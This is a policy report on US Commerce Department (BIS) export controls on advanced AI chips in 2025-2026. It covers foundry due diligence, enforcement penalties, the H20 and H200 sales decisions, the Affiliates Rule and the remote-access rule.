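A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed. It has largely had to trust the customer about whether a chip exceeds the performance thresholds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained why this was unsafe. A customer can lie about performance. The contract may forbid the foundry to study the design file, and the file is hard to interpret anyway. The customer can also have a separate packaging company combine several harmless-looking dies into one powerful chip after the dies leave the foundry.

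In 2023 BIS had tried to help foundries with a red flag for any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds, and the red flag did not cover those chips. The new rule instead starts from the manufacturing process used, which the foundry knows for certain.

The presumption applies to any logic chip (one that processes data, as opposed to storing it) made at the "16/14 nanometre" generation or below, or with transistors that are not flat. That takes in a great many phone, car and network chips as well as AI processors. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, it must assume that the chip belongs to the EAR's top category of AI processors. It then needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

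1. **A trusted designer vouches for the chip.** The designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that TPP and performance density are below the limits. BIS named 33 "approved" designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. It also accepted "authorised" designers, which have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter.
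2. **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
3. **An approved packaging company does so** and confirms the same thing. BIS named 24 of these, including Amkor and ASE.

The limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The slides give no figure for 2028.

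Suppose that a start-up which is neither approved nor authorised orders a 7-nanometre die with 18 billion transistors. It cannot vouch for its own chip, so the outcome depends on who packages the die and how many go into each package:

| What happens to the die | Transistors in the package | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One die, approved packager | 18 billion | Presumption overcome |
| Two dies, approved packager, 2025 | 36 billion | Presumed controlled |
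| Two dies, no HBM, approved packager, 2027 | 36 billion | Presumed controlled, over the 35 billion limit |
| Two dies, no HBM, approved packager, 2029 | 36 billion | Presumption overcome |
| One die, packager not on the list | 18 billion | Presumed controlled |

The two-die chip would not have triggered the old red flag, since 36 billion is well short of 50 billion. The die in the last case is identical to the one in the first, but nobody BIS trusts can say what became of it. The foundry can still apply for a licence when a chip is presumed controlled, so the presumption is not a ban.

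The rule makes it harder for an unknown designer to supply a hidden Chinese customer, but it hardly affects Nvidia. As an approved designer, Nvidia could clear the H20 by stating its TPP and performance density. The rule also does little about the trade Lutnick had described, in which middlemen buy finished Nvidia chips and send them on to China. For that trade, the China workshop gave the older kind of advice, which was to watch for vague descriptions of a product's use, odd shipping routes and customers with almost no web presence.

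The foundry rule required a licence for presumed chips going anywhere in the world, and that worldwide scope came from the AI Diffusion Rule. If the new leaders withdrew the Diffusion Rule, they would also have to decide which destinations the foundry rule would cover.

### Kessler's staff meeting of 27 March

A week after the conference ended, Kessler spoke to BIS employees at a closed meeting. Export Compliance Daily obtained a recording and reported on it in *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties*. Kessler presumably did not expect exporters to hear him, so the recording is better evidence of his intentions than a keynote would be.

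Kessler went a little further than Lutnick on enforcement, saying he sometimes used the word "massive" where Lutnick had said "dramatic". He wanted cases with a high dollar value and a strong deterrent effect, especially against companies diverting technology to China and against Chinese companies operating in other countries.

Kessler departed from Estevez's approach to allies, and to some extent from his own earlier position. In February he had told senators that it was "critical to engage with America's partners and allies" (Kessler (2025), *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*). In March he said that the Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which US and European officials discussed export controls, was "like a curse word". He said BIS would decide what it wanted allies to do, then "go and get it", with a plan ready in case they refused. BIS would also give less attention to the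 Wassenaar Arrangement.

Kessler's reason was the time that talks would take. He put the American technological lead over China at 18 to 36 months and did not intend to spend 12 of them in talks, which by his figures would use up between a third and two thirds of the lead. This is a serious argument, and Kendler had also complained about delays at Wassenaar. But the Biden administration had already got around those delays, without giving up on dialogue, through the plurilateral controls of September 2024. Estevez's point about the drawbacks of acting alone also still applied.

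The tone changed abruptly for the allies. On 19 March, officials from the European Commission, Japan and South Korea shared the conference stage with an American counterpart, and all of them pledged to keep cooperating. In early April, a Commission spokesperson said that BIS had not officially informed it of any plan to withdraw from the talks.

Kessler also wanted his staff to talk less to companies. They could discuss a company's own pending application, but other contact should be "very cabined-in", because BIS would be debating matters that could move markets. That is a fair concern, given how closely investors and Chinese buyers follow chip policy, but the restriction is somewhat at odds with what Lutnick had asked of the same companies nine days before. WTTL's *BIS Update Conference Standing Room Only* (2024) reported that Estevez, too, had wanted the private sector "to step up more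 than it has". BIS under Estevez, however, had not tried to restrict what companies could learn in return. By mid-April 2025, compliance officers were complaining that their usual contacts at BIS had stopped giving them updates, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025).

Kessler was still planning meetings on what else to control and how to step up enforcement quickly, and he did not give his staff a list of rules to keep or drop. He said decisions on the Russia controls would come largely from the White House. He thought BIS was too small for its job, and the administration had just announced a $20 million cut to the bureau's funding.

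## What the government did after the 2025 conference

On 25 March 2025, a week after Lutnick promised exporters a "dramatic increase" in enforcement, BIS announced the new leadership's first large group of Entity List additions. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports 82 additions that month, 32 in September and 29 in October. BIS made no additions in the first half of 2026. The last additions came just before a trade truce with China in November 2025, which may explain the pause. BIS had also lost many senior staff and been through a long government shutdown.

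### Larger fines for older conduct

| Company | BIS penalty | Announced | Exports | When they took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $95 million | July 2025 | Chip-design software and hardware | 2015–2021 |
| Applied Materials | $252 million | February 2026 | Chipmaking machines | 2021–2022 |
| Bosch | $36 million | June 2026 | Sensors and automotive software | September 2020–September 2024 |

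Cadence, an American software company, admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military. One customer was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence also pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and its penalties and forfeitures totalled $140 million.

After BIS put one of its Chinese customers on the Entity List in 2020, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, began sending that customer's machines to South Korea for assembly and then on to China without a licence. According to Miller Chevalier, the company's compliance staff had asked whether the Korean work "substantially transformed" the machines. Customs officials use that test to decide where a product comes from, but it does not appear in the EAR. The machines were worth about $126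 million, and BIS imposed the maximum legal penalty of twice that amount. BIS's *News and Updates* describes the penalty as the second highest in the agency's history, after Seagate's.

Bosch made its products in Germany, but a foreign direct product rule covered them because the factories used equipment based on American technology. The company shipped about $72.4 million of these products to Huawei and its affiliates. It then reported itself and cooperated, and its penalty was half the value of the goods, which was a quarter of the maximum.

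All three companies broke the rules before Lutnick spoke, and the American investigations had also begun by then. Cadence received its first BIS subpoena in 2021, and federal prosecutors subpoenaed Applied Materials in 2022. The new leaders can take credit for how severely BIS settled these cases, but not for finding them.

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July 2026 that BIS's total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase looks smaller over a longer period, because BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023. The 2025 figure also seems to include more than BIS's own fines. Kessler said that BIS's administrative penalties for 2026 were already double those for 2025. Applied Materials and Bosch account for $288 million of the 2026 total, so unless BIS imposed other very large fines that year, its 2025 administrative penalties were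 probably nearer $150 million than $324 million.

Fines rose, and in the Applied Materials case BIS imposed the largest fine the law allowed. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), David Peters, Axelrod's successor as head of enforcement, asked Congress to consider changing the law. He compared BIS's fixed limit of about $374,000 per violation with the limit of about $1.2 million under the law on arms exports. Because BIS can already seek twice a transaction's value, the higher limit would make a difference only for transactions worth less than about $600,000.

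Kessler said that BIS's enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for 669 enforcement positions instead of 299. His request would also raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

### Smuggled AI chips

None of the three big penalties concerned AI processors. Lutnick had complained about middlemen who send finished American chips to China, and the government pursued them mainly through criminal cases. Peters cited indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida for smuggling advanced AI chips. Kessler also cited the indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors must prove such charges in court, but they can seek prison terms, which BIS cannot do in a civil settlement.

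The most politically damaging investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. US investigators began looking into it in 2024 on suspicion that advanced chips had gone to restricted destinations. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reported that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation. No charges have been made public so far.

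How that happened is disputed. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Kessler, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* that the inquiry then stalled. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

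Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, acknowledged in testimony to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2 December 2026). A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show what warnings the company received.

### The H20 and the AI Diffusion Rule

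The new administration's first big decision on chips tightened the controls. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips. This closed the gap in the 2023 formula, which had ignored bandwidth.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assures it that licences would follow. Lutnick, who in March had described American chips in China as a failure of enforcement, told CNBC the aim was to sell China enough that its developers became "addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the decision to a deal on magnets made from rare earths, whose supply China dominates. BIS published no rule for either H20 decision.

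When BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, it promised a replacement. It also warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend AI chips risked violating US controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. BIS suspected that Huawei had obtained the chips through violations of US controls, and the EAR forbid companies to deal in an item if they know a violation has occurred. The warning gave data centres outside China a reason to avoid Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

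BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule. In February 2026 it sent the White House a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026). The Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations when Miller Chevalier reviewed BIS's work that summer.

This caused some confusion about older rules. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips even at a site outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explained that the requirement dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights.

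### Foreign factories in China and the Affiliates Rule

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was ending the Validated End-User (VEU) status of foreign-owned chip factories in China, which had exempted them from individual licences. Three facilities lost the status at the end of the year. BIS said it would grant licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Kessler argued that the old arrangement had put American companies at a disadvantage, since no American-owned factory had the same privilege. The three sites belonged to South Korean companies, which now needed BIS's approval to supply their own factories.

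The Affiliates Rule, announced a month later, covered far more companies. The Entity List had applied only to the parties it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary. Under the new rule, any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties faced the same restrictions. The rule added holdings together, so a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another was restricted. A significant minority stake held by a listed party counted as a red flag.

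Exporters had one day's notice. Estevez had argued that lists are easier to evade than country-wide controls, and this rule addressed one of the easiest ways to evade a list. It also required sellers to find out who owned their customers, which Timura and Toussaint noted was especially hard for small firms. They estimated that the rule newly restricted tens of thousands of parties.

BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, under a truce between President Trump and President Xi in which China also paused some of its own export controls. The suspension, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published that November, was to last until 9 November 2026, when the rule would automatically take effect again. Four days before that date, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

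Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China would also extend its suspension of restrictions on 16 American organisations for the same two months, under an agreement from the eighth round of trade talks. As of early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule is still suspended, and exporters have about five weeks to prepare in case it returns.

### Selling the H200 to China

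On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. BIS put this into effect the following month with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, which is 6.7 times that of the H20, and has more and faster memory.

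An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- The sales must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers or divert foundry capacity from them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

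The volume limit is generous. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American users, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China, ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country such as Poland.

Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This resembles Lutnick's argument about the H20. When Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they also write software for them, and Huawei loses customers and revenue that it could spend on better processors. By late 2025 the H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best product, and the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

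Critics answered that the controls' main achievement was China's shortage of good processors. The Institute for Progress, which had opposed H20 sales, argued that Chinese manufacturers could not make enough competitive chips, so American exports would add to China's computing power and reduce the US lead. The conditions would also be hard to enforce because, although an American laboratory can test a chip before export, BIS has little means of checking who uses it inside a Chinese data centre.

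The dispute depends largely on what Chinese companies would do without the H200. If Huawei could supply them with as much computing power, refusing to sell would mostly cost Nvidia money. If Huawei's output is limited, as the critics say, Chinese companies would probably buy H200s as well as every chip it can make, so Huawei would lose few sales and China would gain computing power. The administration's argument is therefore weakest while Chinese chips are scarce. The Chinese government can also tell companies to buy domestic chips, which would limit their dependence on Nvidia whatever the US government allows.

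### Remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips that it could not import. BIS had left this issue open in October 2023. Its rule on the issue took effect on 19 November 2026, after the Megaspeed affair had become a scandal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a seller anywhere in the world to get a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H100s. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked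 and operate as one.

Suppose an operator in Singapore rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company. The chips' combined TPP is about 7.9 million, which is below the threshold. If the operator then rents 300 more to a second Chinese company at a linked site, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the licence requirement applies, even if the operator bought the chips for other customers and changed their use later. Data centres already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

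The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Shipments to American companies' data centres there are exempt if the seller reports them. BIS also made it harder for foundries to clear chips from some designers it has not approved. It kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so processors made in Taiwan remained under US jurisdiction after the Diffusion Rule ended.

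In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. An exporter who had followed only the speeches of BIS's leaders would not have heard from the officials who wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.

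### Export controls in trade deals

Lutnick had promised to use trade deals to bring other countries' controls into line with America's, and he obtained some commitments. In August 2025 the European Union said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with those of the US. Malaysia went further in October, signing an agreement to align with US export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. BIS still added Malaysia to its licence requirements 13 months later, which suggests it did not consider the promise enough to prevent diversion.

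The United Arab Emirates (UAE) received much better treatment. In July 2026 BIS moved it into a more trusted group of countries and allowed its government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI projects with investment in American data centres. The administration used access to chips in this case to obtain money and military support as well as stricter controls.

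Bargaining with China led the United States to loosen its own controls. In May 2025 the government told Cadence and its competitors that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China, then withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. It eased its restrictions on the H20 chip within two weeks, and the Affiliates Rule in November. China made concessions in return, and access to its rare earths matters to American industry, including arms makers. But each exchange gave Beijing reason to think that new US controls were open to negotiation. Timura and Toussaint called this use of the controls as a "diplomatic bargaining chip" a departure from past practice.

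### Fewer ways to hear from BIS

In March 2025 Kessler had told his staff to limit their conversations with companies, and BIS soon applied the same approach to its advisory committees, groups of outside experts who advise the agency on technology and regulations. Part of each committee meeting is open to the public. In June 2025 a BIS employee said at one of these public sessions that the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of listed companies. BIS issued that rule, the Affiliates Rule, more than three months later.

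Officials and industry representatives told Export Compliance Daily that BIS's policy changed after that meeting. *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reported that BIS planned to limit most public sessions to 15 minutes and that officials would need senior approval to give updates. The June sessions had gone on for hours, but the public part of the September meeting lasted 36 seconds, with every outside caller muted.

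Kessler's worry about moving markets is a reason not to discuss future rules, but companies also lost a place to ask how existing rules worked. The arrangement continued into 2026, when a notice for a June meeting on emerging technology set aside 15 minutes for the public and up to six and a half hours for the closed session (Federal Register, 2026). In November, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) described the department as emphasising enforcement while "engaging less with industry".

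BIS does not appear to have held or announced an Update Conference for 2026. The most recent presentations on its conference page are from March 2025. BIS also does not seem to have announced a cancellation or postponement, though it did announce the change when it moved the 2023 meeting.
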